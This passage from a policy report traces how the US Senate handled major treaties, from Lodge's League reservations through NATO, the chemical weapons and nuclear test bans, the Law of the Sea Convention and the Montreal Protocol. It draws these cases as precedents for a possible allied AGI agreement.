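| Domestic questions | The United States alone decides which these are | Outside the organisation's jurisdiction |
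| Monroe Doctrine | Outside the League's jurisdiction | Unimpaired |
| Withdrawal | The United States alone judges whether it has met its obligations | Entirely at American discretion |

The 1947 article makes the same comparison. It suggests that the administration deliberately kept out of the Charter all the important matters to which a Senate majority had objected in 1920, perhaps to avoid another defeat, or perhaps because officials had come to think the League's model unworkable. The claim that all of them were kept out is slightly too strong. Lodge had refused any duty to pay the League's expenses until Congress provided the money, but the Charter lets the General Assembly set each member's share. Senators also accepted three Assembly seats for the Soviet Union, though the Senate had objected strongly to the British Empire's six in the League. The Assembly could only make recommendations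 on security, which probably made unequal votes easier to accept.

The Charter also created the International Court of Justice, which replaced the court that senators had rejected ten years earlier. It too could hear a case only with the consent of the countries involved. When the Senate agreed in 1946 to accept the new court's jurisdiction more generally, Connally added a condition excluding domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America". The United States could therefore decide for itself which cases were domestic, much as it could have under Lodge's fourth reservation.

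### How NATO's promise was worded

The Charter did not commit the United States to defend anyone in particular, and after 1945 Soviet vetoes made it of little use to Western Europe. In June 1948 the Senate passed the Vandenberg Resolution with a handful of votes against. It advised the President to pursue regional defence arrangements by constitutional process, provided that the partners also helped themselves and one another. Republicans controlled the Senate, so Truman, a Democrat, had the other party's approval for the policy before serious negotiations on the North Atlantic Treaty began.

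The Europeans wanted a firm guarantee. In the Brussels Treaty of March 1948, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had promised an attacked partner "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". Connally and Vandenberg would not accept an automatic commitment to fight, and Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, consulted them while he settled the text. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one ally in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, and each ally must help by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Article 11 requires the parties to carry out the treaty "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes", the principle Connally had put before the Senate in 1943.

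The Senate consented to the North Atlantic Treaty on 21 July 1949 by 82 to 13, without reservations. Robert Taft, a prominent Republican, voted no because he thought the treaty would oblige the United States to arm Western Europe.

NATO's Article 5 left Congress's war power about where Lodge's second reservation would have left it, since both let the United States decide whether to fight. But Article 5 requires each ally to help in some way it chooses, whereas Lodge's reservation accepted no duty by default. Senators accepted the Article 5 commitment to 11 foreign countries that most Americans considered friendly and that faced one obvious threat. The League's Article 10 had covered every member, wherever it was and whoever attacked it.

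The United States took on much more than Article 5 required. Within two years an American general commanded NATO's forces in Europe and Truman was sending four more divisions there. In 1951 the Senate approved those divisions in a nonbinding resolution, which also asked him not to send others without Congress's approval. The treaty gave senators no binding say over how far the commitment would grow.

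### The reaction of the early 1950s

Some senators soon wanted tighter limits on all international agreements. John Bricker, an Ohio Republican, proposed amending the Constitution so that treaties could not override it or change American law without further legislation. His supporters feared that United Nations human rights treaties would override state laws, including those on racial segregation. They also resented wartime executive agreements such as the one Roosevelt made with Britain and the Soviet Union at Yalta. More than 60 senators sponsored the proposal.

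President Dwight Eisenhower, himself a Republican, opposed the amendment. In April 1953, while senators were considering it, the Department of Justice (1953) defended the existing treaty power by pointing out that weak control over treaties under the Articles of Confederation had helped bring about the Constitution. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles also announced that the United States would not join the human rights covenants the United Nations was drafting.

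Bricker's own text failed in February 1954. The next day senators voted on a milder version by Walter George, a Georgia Democrat, which required an act of Congress before an international agreement other than a treaty could take effect as American law. It received 60 votes to 31, one short of two-thirds. It might still have failed later, because an amendment also needed two-thirds of the House and three-quarters of the states. The vote came less than five years after the Senate approved NATO, and many of the senators who had supported that binding alliance now tried to limit agreements that a President makes without them. A President who shared control of AGI with allies by executive agreement would risk a similar reaction, even from senators who favoured the alliance.

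### Adding allies

The Senate has approved every enlargement of NATO, though not always easily. It approved the admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1998 by 80 to 19, seven more countries in 2003 by 96 to 0, Montenegro in 2017 by 97 to 2 and North Macedonia in 2019 by 91 to 2.

On 3 August 2022, less than a month after the allies signed the protocols, the Senate approved Finland and Sweden's accession to NATO by 95 to 1. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, voted no because he thought the United States should concentrate on China rather than take on more commitments in Europe. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, voted "present". Even with the parties so divided, a large bipartisan majority was still willing to commit the United States to defending more countries.

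The Senate approved NATO membership for Finland and Sweden in 2022 under unusually good conditions. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, and both countries had capable armed forces. The accession protocols also extended a promise that the United States had already made to 29 other allies, and they gave nobody a say over American forces. An allied AGI agreement would be harder to word this way. If it let each party take whatever action it deemed necessary, as the NATO treaty does, the United States would keep full control of its own systems, and its allies would gain little by signing.

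The 95 senators also voted under Joe Biden, a President who supported the alliance, and some have since left the Senate. But Congress continued to support NATO after the vote, and in December 2023 it passed a statute that bars a President from leaving the alliance without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress.

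## Why did the chemical weapons ban pass and the nuclear test ban fail?

President Clinton, a Democrat, asked a Republican-controlled Senate to approve two worldwide weapons bans. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 in April 1997. In October 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would have banned all nuclear explosions, by 51 to 48. Both times, Trent Lott was majority leader and Jesse Helms chaired the Foreign Relations Committee.

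Democrats supported both treaties almost unanimously, so Republicans decided the results. Twenty-nine Republicans voted for the chemical weapons ban, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997). Based on the roll call in the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, 23 of the 27 who were still in the Senate in October 1999 voted against the test ban. If those 23 had voted yes, the test ban would have had 71 votes.

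| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No making, storing or using chemical weapons | No nuclear explosions |
| Foreign inspection | Routine visits to declared sites, and visits to any other site that another party challenges | Visits after a suspicious event, if 30 of the 51 countries on the treaty's council agree |
| What the country had already given up | Most of its stockpile, which a law required it to destroy | Nuclear test explosions, since 1992 |
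| Hearings | More than 14 | Three days |
| Conditions in the resolution | 28 | Six safeguards |
| Democrats | 45 for | 44 for, 1 "present" |
| Republicans | 29 for, 26 against | 4 for, 50 against |
| Independents | None | 1 against |

### Weapons the country was already destroying

Countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention must destroy their chemical weapons and the factories that made them. American law already required much of this. In 1985 Congress had ordered the armed forces to destroy nearly all of their ageing stockpile, and by 1997 the legal deadline was 2004, more than two years before the convention's deadline of April 2007.

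Inspection was the larger new burden. The treaty's agency in The Hague, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, would routinely inspect American chemical plants, and other countries could request additional inspections. Chemical companies had the most reason to object, but their main trade association backed the treaty. The association had advised the negotiators on inspections, and American firms stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined.

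The convention also had Republican origins. Negotiations began under President Ronald Reagan, and George H. W. Bush's administration signed it in January 1993. According to Leklem's *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party*, its supporters included General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Colin Powell and Brent Scowcroft, who had both served under Bush.

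Three Republican former secretaries of defence, James Schlesinger, Caspar Weinberger and Donald Rumsfeld, testified against the Chemical Weapons Convention. Opponents argued that the governments most likely to use chemical weapons would stay out or cheat, and that inspectors would miss small stocks. They also thought that Articles X and XI, which encourage help with chemical defences and trade in chemical technology, would assist countries such as Iran. Supporters conceded that inspection was imperfect. One supporter argued in a Senate speech published by GovInfo that strict verification standards had made sense when Soviet cheating could threaten the country's survival, but that the Cold War was over.

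The Senate also faced a deadline. Because 65 countries had ratified the convention, it was due to take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States joined. Refusing to ratify would have left the United States with no vote in the new organisation.

### Twenty-eight conditions

Supporters had nearly lost a year earlier. Helms's committee sent the convention to the full Senate in April 1996, and Senate leaders planned a vote for that September. Then Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for President, publicly opposed the convention, and Lott called off the vote at the administration's request.

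In early 1997 Lott and the White House set up negotiations over conditions, with Helms and Joe Biden, the senior Democrat on the committee, leading the talks between senators. Over two and a half months they agreed on 28, as Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, told reporters that April. The convention prohibits reservations, but several of these conditions reduced its burden on the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* describes them all, including these four:

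- If a site's owner refuses entry, the government must obtain a search warrant before inspectors go in.
- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
- The country's regular annual payment to the organisation may not exceed $25 million, adjusted for inflation, unless Congress waives the cap.
- American forces may still use riot control agents, such as tear gas, in peacekeeping and some other operations.

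The Arms Control Association noted that other parties might question the last of these, because the convention forbids using riot control agents "as a method of warfare". In 1998 Congress went further and let the President refuse any inspection he judged a threat to national security.

Helms's resolution of ratification also contained five conditions that supporters called "killers", because Clinton could not have met them in time or at all. One would have made the United States wait until China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had ratified. Another required the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to have high confidence that it could detect a violation involving a single ton of chemical agent. Under the deal that brought the treaty to the floor, senators could strike each condition by a simple majority, and they struck all five.

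The administration made other concessions unrelated to chemical weapons. Leklem reports that it agreed to merge the government's arms control agency into the State Department. Lott also scheduled a vote on a rival bill, which let the treaty's opponents show they were against poison gas.

Dole changed his mind the day before the vote, citing the improvements. On the day of the vote, Clinton wrote to Lott that he would be prepared to withdraw from the convention if other countries abused Articles X or XI in a way that jeopardised the supreme interests of the United States. Lott then announced that he would vote yes, saying the country would be "marginally better off" inside the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A Republican staff member told Leklem that Lott's decision helped some first-term Republicans to vote yes. Other Senate staff thought it mattered more that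 he had let the treaty reach the floor.

### Twelve days to a vote

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Helms refused to take it up until his committee had voted on two other agreements, the Kyoto Protocol and changes to a treaty on missile defences, neither of which Clinton had submitted. In July 1999 all 45 Democrats signed a letter asking Helms for hearings. When he refused, Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, threatened to hold up other Senate business.

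Lott was confident that he had the votes to defeat the treaty, and he surprised the Democrats by offering an early vote. On 1 October the Senate agreed unanimously to vote on 12 October. The Arms Control Association puts the floor debate at 18 hours and the Acronym Institute puts it at 14. The Democrats accepted partly because they thought that leaving the treaty in committee could do as much damage as defeat. If they had refused, the Senate might not have considered the treaty until mid-2001.

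The agreement left little room for the bargaining that had saved the chemical weapons ban. Each party could offer only one amendment to the resolution of ratification. Only one of the three days of hearings was in the Foreign Relations Committee, which had spent 23 days on the INF Treaty, a 1987 ban on a class of American and Soviet missiles, and 19 on START I.

On 8 October Clinton asked the Senate to delay the vote "because we don't have the votes", as the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Seeks Delay in Vote on Test-Ban Treaty Ahead of Sure Defeat* (1999) reported. Lott was willing if Clinton promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton refused because he feared the promise would limit his options in a diplomatic emergency.

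Sixty-two senators, including the Republicans Richard Lugar and John Warner, wrote to the two party leaders on 12 October that they preferred to postpone the vote. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, offered not to seek a vote before 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances", and Lott tentatively agreed. But changing the original agreement required the consent of all 100 senators, and a small group of conservatives, including Helms and Jon Kyl of Arizona, refused because they wanted to defeat the treaty.

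Democrats then tried to take the treaty off the Senate's calendar, a step that needed only a simple majority. Lott made the motion a test of party loyalty, and it failed on a party-line vote of 55 to 45. Before that vote, Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, asked for 15 minutes to speak, and Lott objected, according to the Congressional Record (1999). Byrd later voted "present" on the treaty, which fell at least 18 votes short.

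### Hidden tests and ageing warheads

The test ban would prohibit nuclear explosions of any size. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world, including seismic stations that detect vibrations in the ground. A country could try to hide a test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the vibrations. In 1999 the CIA could not tell whether Russia was secretly conducting small tests at its Arctic site.

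The treaty's defenders agreed that some small tests might escape detection but argued that these would not matter militarily. Clinton added that the treaty's monitoring stations and the right to request an inspection would give the United States tools it otherwise lacked.

Opponents also doubted that the United States could maintain its warheads without testing them. The country had stopped testing in 1992 and was developing "stockpile stewardship", a programme of simulations and laboratory experiments that cost $4.5 billion a year. Schlesinger told senators that confidence in the warheads would inevitably decline and that the programme would not be fully operational for another ten years. He particularly objected to the ban being permanent.

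The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories gave the treaty only limited support. They said the country was heading into "uncharted waters". When Carl Levin, a Democratic senator, pressed them, they supported the treaty on condition that Congress fully funded stewardship and the Senate adopted six safeguards that Clinton had announced in 1995. One was to keep the ability to resume testing. Another was that the President would be prepared to leave the treaty if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a warhead type they considered critical.

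William Cohen, the Secretary of Defense and a former Republican senator, endorsed the treaty on these terms, as did the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The resolution included all six safeguards, but only four Republicans voted for it. Britain's Tony Blair, France's Jacques Chirac and Germany's Gerhard Schröder had urged senators in a joint *New York Times* article to approve the treaty, with no visible effect.

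### Would more time have saved the test ban?

After the vote Clinton blamed partisanship and a reckless process, while Lott blamed the treaty, and both had a point. Earlier that year the Senate had held Clinton's impeachment trial, and many Republicans had committed to voting no before hearing any witnesses. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* reported criticism that the White House had lobbied too little for two years and had not taken Republican objections seriously. Conditions like those of 1997 might have won over some of the 23 Republicans.

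Conditions like those attached to the chemical weapons ban would probably not have won over enough senators to pass the test ban. Senator Lugar had supported earlier arms control treaties and signed the letter asking for a delay, but he opposed the test ban because he doubted that it could be verified and that the stockpile stewardship program would work. Requiring search warrants or capping payments could answer objections to inspections, but no condition could show in 1999 that warheads would stay reliable for decades without testing. A delay would have avoided a public defeat but not necessarily won approval.

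According to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), the consensus among Republicans who voted no was that the country should continue its testing moratorium. They accepted this restraint as a policy that a President could reverse, but not as a permanent legal duty. The moratorium therefore did little to help the treaty, although a similar step had helped the chemical weapons ban. American law already required the destruction of the chemical weapons, whereas the country still had the ability to test, which senators valued.

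The two treaties also differed in what would happen if the Senate rejected them. The test ban cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States, have ratified it, so the Senate's rejection kept things as they were. An allied AGI compact would resemble the test ban in this respect, because it would mean little without the United States.

### American testing since 1999

The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), officials in the first Trump administration discussed a test in 2020, but both that administration and Biden's later reaffirmed the moratorium. The test ban treaty remains with the Foreign Relations Committee.

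In October 2025 Trump announced he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would not include nuclear explosions (Fortune, 2025). But a White House official said that "nothing has been eliminated from consideration", according to a news report republished by the University of Arizona. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) estimated that preparing a contained underground test would take at least 36 months.

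Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia and China of conducting very small nuclear tests, which both deny. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of such tests (NNSA, 2026). Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that the agency used a large cavity about 300 metres down to imitate decoupling, in which a cavity muffles the shock from a nuclear test. It also reported that Washington had not said clearly whether it would resume explosive nuclear tests.

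Evidence since 1999 has favored the treaty's supporters on one technical dispute and its opponents on the other. According to the Arms Control Association, the Energy Department has said it does not need explosive tests to maintain the arsenal, so Schlesinger's fear about the warheads has not come true so far. The opponents were right that small tests are hard to detect. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected site until the treaty takes effect, so the Senate's refusal has helped block one way to settle accusations of secret testing.

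By August 2026 the test ban treaty had 179 parties but still lacked nine of the 44 required ratifications, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia revoked its ratification, one of the nine, in 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States. In November 2026 a Russian envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, said Russia would respond if the United States resumed nuclear testing, according to Report's *В РФ заявили, что ответят на возобновление ядерных испытаний США* (2026).

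### The concessions behind earlier nuclear treaties

Most nuclear arms treaties that reached a Senate vote passed easily, often after the President had promised to strengthen the forces the treaty did not limit.

| Treaty and year of Senate action | What it limited | Vote | Main concession or assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | 80–19 | Continued underground testing and three other safeguards |
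| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1969 | Helping other countries to get nuclear weapons | 83–15 | No new duty to defend anyone, and no change to NATO's nuclear arrangements |
| SALT II, 1979 | Long-range missiles and bombers | None | Higher defence spending and a new missile |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 93–5 | No later reinterpretation without the Senate |
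| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear warheads, to 1,550 deployed on each side | 71–26 | About $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex |

In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty on four conditions, which President John F. Kennedy accepted. He promised an active programme of underground tests, modern laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere and better detection of foreign tests. The United States conducted most of its 1,030 nuclear tests after the treaty took effect. Clinton's safeguards for the 1996 treaty repeated much of Kennedy's list but could not include underground testing, which the new treaty banned. The substitute, stockpile stewardship, was unfinished when the Senate voted.

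The Non-Proliferation Treaty placed most of its burden on countries without nuclear weapons, which promised to accept inspections and not to acquire such weapons, while the United States kept its arsenal. Even so, the Senate put off a vote after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Richard Nixon, who had urged delay while running for President, asked for approval once in office, and the Senate approved the treaty in March 1969. Jimmy Carter tried to win support for SALT II with military spending, but he withdrew the treaty before any vote.

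Reagan's INF Treaty shows how much inspection senators will accept when the other side gives up more. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and in return Soviet inspectors could be stationed outside a missile plant in Utah for up to 13 years. The main dispute was about the Senate's own role. Reagan's officials had tried to reinterpret an earlier treaty on missile defences to allow more testing, so senators added a condition that a President must keep to the meaning he and the Senate shared when it gave its consent. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate has attached the same condition, the Biden Amendment, to later arms control treaties.

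The clearest bargain came with New START, President Obama's 2010 treaty with Russia. Jon Kyl, one of the conservatives who had blocked the 1999 delay, was by then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate. He argued that the country should not cut deployed warheads while its weapons laboratories and factories were decaying. The administration had planned to spend $80 billion on them over ten years, and in November 2010 it raised the plan to about $85 billion. It also planned to spend more than $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers. The three laboratory directors endorsed the larger plan in writing, without the hesitation lab directors had shown in 1999.

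Obama also wrote to senators that the treaty would not limit American missile defences, and he pressed for a vote in December, before the Republicans elected in November took office. Kyl voted no, but thirteen Republicans voted yes, including Lamar Alexander and Bob Corker of Tennessee, who had both pushed for the money and whose state has one of the main weapons plants.

Offering the money was easier for Obama than changing the treaty, which would have meant reopening negotiations with Russia. The promise was also easier to break, because Congress sets spending each year. For 2012, it gave the weapons complex about $400 million less than Obama had requested.

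## Why was the ozone treaty approved while the Law of the Sea Convention still waits?

Obama won votes for New START by promising money for weapons factories. A President has less to trade when a treaty concerns the oceans, the atmosphere or human rights, so the treaty's terms and its supporters at home matter more. In March 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, by 83 to 0. In September 2022 it approved a major extension, the Kigali Amendment, by 69 to 27. The Senate received the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea in October 1994 but has never voted on it, although the Navy, the oil industry and Presidents of both parties have asked it to.

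### What the Law of the Sea Convention would cost

The 1982 Convention covers almost every use of the oceans. A coastal country has full authority up to 12 nautical miles from its shore and exclusive rights to fish, oil and minerals up to 200. Ships and aircraft of every country may cross the high seas and pass through straits. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2007), the Convention gives the United States the largest 200-mile zone of any country. Few opponents object to these rules. Senators Jim DeMint and David Vitter, who led the opposition in 2007, agreed that the navigation provisions had merit but objected to the Convention's seabed authority, its tribunals and the payments it requires.

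No country owns the deep seabed beyond national limits. The International Seabed Authority, an organisation in Jamaica that had fewer than 40 employees in 2007, licenses mining in this area. All its members sit in an Assembly, and a smaller Council makes most of the important decisions.

The Convention also makes dispute settlement compulsory, so one member can take another to a tribunal or arbitration panel without needing its consent each time. Members can choose which kind of body hears their cases and can exclude disputes over sea boundaries, military activities, some law enforcement and matters before the UN Security Council.

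The payments come from Article 82. A country's continental shelf, the underwater extension of its land, sometimes stretches beyond 200 miles, and the Convention lets the country keep the oil and gas there. Countries with narrow shelves wanted national rights to end at 200 miles, but they accepted the longer limit in exchange for a share of the production. According to UNCLOS Debate's *Article 82*, a coastal country pays nothing for a site's first five years of production, then 1% of the value or volume produced in the sixth year. The rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year, and it stays there.

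Suppose an American oilfield 250 miles offshore produces $1 billion of oil every year for 20 years.

| Year of production | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0% | Nothing |
| 6 | 1% | $10 million |
| 7 | 2% | $20 million |
| 8 to 11 | 3% to 6% | $30 million, rising to $60 million |
| 12 to 20 | 7% | $70 million a year |
| Total | 4.2% of all output | $840 million |

Most fields produce less as they age, which lowers the total payments because the highest rates apply to the smallest output. If this field's output fell by 10% a year, it would produce about $8.8 billion of oil over the 20 years, and the payments would total about $223 million, or 2.5% of the oil's value.

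The coastal government, not the oil company, owes the money. Washington has often charged a royalty of 18.75% on deep-water leases, which would bring in $187.5 million a year from the steady field. From the twelfth year, Washington would pass on $70 million of that to the Authority, which distributes the payments among the Convention's members, with particular regard to the poorest and landlocked countries. The Council must agree by consensus on the rules for sharing the money. The United States would have a permanent seat on the Council, so it could block a rule it disliked, but it could not cancel its duty to pay.

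Article 82 of the Law of the Sea Convention promises other countries a fixed share of a national resource's value. Few worldwide treaties do this, so the reaction to it is a useful precedent for sharing the gains from AGI. DeMint and Vitter called the payments taxes and thought it unwise to give an international organisation "taxing authority". Opponents wrote in *Letter to Harry Reid, Majority Leader of the United States Senate* (Vote Smart) that the United States would have to transfer billions of dollars, some of it to hostile governments. The example suggests the total could reach billions, but only if several large fields produced for decades. Supporters answered that the obligation was modest and that Washington could reduce its foreign aid to a country by whatever that country received, according to *Revenue sharing agreements in UNCLOS are not a reason to reject* (UNCLOS Debate).

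### Reagan's objections and the 1994 revision

Richard Nixon proposed a treaty on the oceans in 1970, and the United States helped to negotiate it from 1973. In January 1982 Ronald Reagan announced he would support ratification if other governments changed the rules on seabed mining. One of his six conditions was that the treaty be likely to win the Senate's consent, and he warned that the Senate would not accept the forced transfer of private technology or money for national liberation movements (Reagan Library (1982)). The conference adopted the text that April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. In July Reagan refused to sign it, though he praised the parts on navigation.

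In March 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the Convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea without joining (Reagan Library (1983)). He also claimed a 200-mile economic zone and kept American companies free to mine the deep seabed. This gave the country most of the Convention's benefits without the parts he disliked.

Britain and other allies shared his concerns about mining. George H. W. Bush's administration prepared for new talks, which led to a second agreement in July 1994. The new agreement prevails where it conflicts with the original mining rules.

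| Reagan's objection in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|
| The United States had too little say | It has a permanent seat on the Council, and decisions that create substantive duties or affect budgets need its consent |
| Companies would have to transfer technology | The requirement is gone |
| The rules would deter mining | The controls on production that ignored the market are gone |
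| Amendments could bind the country without its approval | The United States must approve the adoption of any change to the mining rules |

The last change did not fully meet Reagan's condition, because he had also wanted amendments to require the Senate's consent. An American representative on the Council could still allow an amendment, which could later take effect for the United States without a Senate vote. The committee's resolution of ratification addressed this by requiring the government to follow the Constitution's treaty clause for such amendments.

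The UN General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, 1994). Most NATO members joined the Convention only after this revision, and by 2007 Turkey and the United States were the only members still outside it.

Some Republicans thought the revision did not address Reagan's real objection. DeMint and Vitter quoted his diary for 29 June 1982, where he wrote that he would not sign "even without seabed mining provisions". His chief negotiator, James Malone, argued in 1995 that the treaty still aimed to redistribute wealth. The diary is good evidence that Reagan privately objected to more than the mining rules. But he had publicly promised that year to support a corrected treaty, and two of his Secretaries of State, Alexander Haig and George Shultz, later asked the Senate to approve the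 Convention.

### Two committee approvals and no vote

Bill Clinton sent the Convention and the 1994 agreement to the Senate a month before Republicans won control of it. Helms, the new committee chairman, held no hearings on them. But in 1996 the Senate consented to another part of the law of the sea, an agreement on fish that move between national waters and the high seas. A country can join that agreement without joining the Convention, as the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention* explains.

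After Helms retired, George W. Bush's administration listed the Convention among five "urgent" treaties. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, then chaired by the Republican Richard Lugar, approved it by 19 to 0 in February 2004, according to the committee's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2004). Senate leaders never scheduled a vote of the full Senate.

Bush himself asked the Senate to approve the Convention in May 2007. That October the committee approved it again, by 17 to 4, with six Republicans in favour and four against. The Washington Times' *Senate Panel OKs Sea Treaty, but Fight Looms* (2007) reported that Republican leaders were trying to collect 34 signatures on a letter of opposition to persuade Bush and the Democrats to put off a vote. The Democrats controlled the schedule and did not call a vote.

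John Kerry, the committee's chairman, tried again in 2012. He brought the Secretaries of State and Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to testify together, and he planned a vote after the November elections. James Inhofe of Oklahoma organised a letter opposing the treaty, and 31 Republican senators signed it. On 16 July three more Republicans, Johnny Isakson, Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte, announced that they would vote no, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is All Hope LOST for the Law of the Sea Treaty?*. That brought the number of opponents to 34, just enough to block the treaty. Kerry's spokeswoman still predicted that the Senate would eventually approve it.

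The committee has taken no action since those hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS)*. In July 2025 Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, introduced a non-binding resolution urging the Senate to consent. BillTrack50 lists 12 sponsors, only three of them Republicans. The resolution was still in committee in April 2026. E&E News says Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska and one of its sponsors, faces a "steep climb".

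In April 2025, however, Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for deep seabed mining under a 1980 American law, which bypasses the Authority.

### Why the Navy and industry were not enough

In 2007 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard support for the Law of the Sea Convention from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, every living Chief of Naval Operations, the Chamber of Commerce, the American Petroleum Institute, shipping companies and environmental groups. Five organisations, most of them small conservative groups, sent letters opposing it.

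The Convention's supporters had trouble showing what the country would lose by waiting. American ships had relied on its navigation rules since 1983, so opponents could reply that the Navy was doing fine without the treaty, as The Washington Times (2012) reported. Supporters warned that other members could amend the rules without the United States and that it had no part in the commission that reviews continental shelf claims. These disadvantages were real but grew slowly, and senators faced no deadline like the one that helped the chemical weapons ban. In December 2023 the State Department announced the outer limits of the country's extended shelf, which covers about a million square kilometres, even though the United States had not joined. Some governments dispute that claim, but the announcement made joining look even less urgent.

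Industry's support was broad, but probably not intense. Reagan said in 1982 that the market did not yet justify mining the deep seabed, and in 2007 the committee still described the seabed mining industry as undeveloped. Oil companies wanted secure rights beyond 200 miles for future drilling, but most of their existing business was closer to shore. A conservative senator who supported the treaty would anger committed opponents to help companies that had no urgent need for it.

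The argument over tribunals was harder to settle. Gordon England, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, assured senators in the *Statement of Gordon England* that they could keep international tribunals away from American military activities. The committee's resolution of ratification excluded those activities and declared that each country alone decides which of its activities are military. DeMint and Vitter pointed out that the Convention does not give countries that right, so a tribunal might decide the question itself.

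A later case supports their concern. In 2018 Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, and when Ukraine went to the Convention's tribunal, Russia relied on its own exclusion for military activities. The tribunal decided in 2019 that it had to assess the facts objectively, and its preliminary view was that the seizure looked more like law enforcement. The United States would have stated its position more strongly than Russia did, by making that position a condition of its consent. But a tribunal might not accept the condition, because the Convention bars reservations that it does not expressly allow.

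The opponents made a weaker argument when they called the Convention a "backdoor Kyoto", a reference to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. They cited a case in which Ireland used the Convention against a British nuclear fuel plant on land. The tribunal accepted the case in 2001 but only ordered the two governments to cooperate and did not stop the plant. The committee's majority answered that the Convention only requires members to take international rules on land-based pollution into account and does not apply the Kyoto Protocol to the United States.

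Both sides had a point about the Authority's budget. Opponents objected that the United States would pay about 22% of the costs but have only one of more than 150 votes in the Assembly. Supporters replied that the Assembly decides on spending only after a Finance Committee recommends it, and that the five largest contributors are guaranteed seats on that committee. That guarantee ends once mining pays for the Authority's administration, so the United States could then lose its committee seat, though it would keep its seat on the Council.

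Portman and Ayotte accepted the aims of protecting the Navy's rights and American resources, but objected more generally that the treaty would bind the country to "yet-unknown requirements and liabilities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sea Treaty all but dead, 34 GOP senators oppose*. This is a serious objection to any treaty that sets up a permanent organisation, because nobody can list the organisation's future decisions in advance. They also raised it in an election year, when both were possible vice-presidential candidates. Lugar, the treaty's leading Republican supporter, had lost his party's primary in May.

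### What the ozone treaty required of producers

Reagan refused to sign the Law of the Sea Convention, but five years later he agreed to the Montreal Protocol. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The 1987 text required developed countries to hold production and use at 1986 levels, then cut both by half by 1999.

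The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had long resisted regulation. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and an environmental group had sued to make the government go further. By 1986 DuPont and the industry's main lobbying group supported international limits. A treaty, unlike an American law, would also bind their European and Japanese competitors. DuPont also expected to sell substitutes, which would be profitable only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. The Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so producers stood to lose markets if the Senate refused to approve it.

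The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol without a vote against, although it has features that senators disliked in the Law of the Sea Convention. Under Article 2, two-thirds of the parties can vote to speed up cuts in chemicals that the treaty already covers, if those parties account for enough of the world's use. The decision binds every party. The United States was one of the largest users in 1987, so its vote carried weight, but it had no veto.

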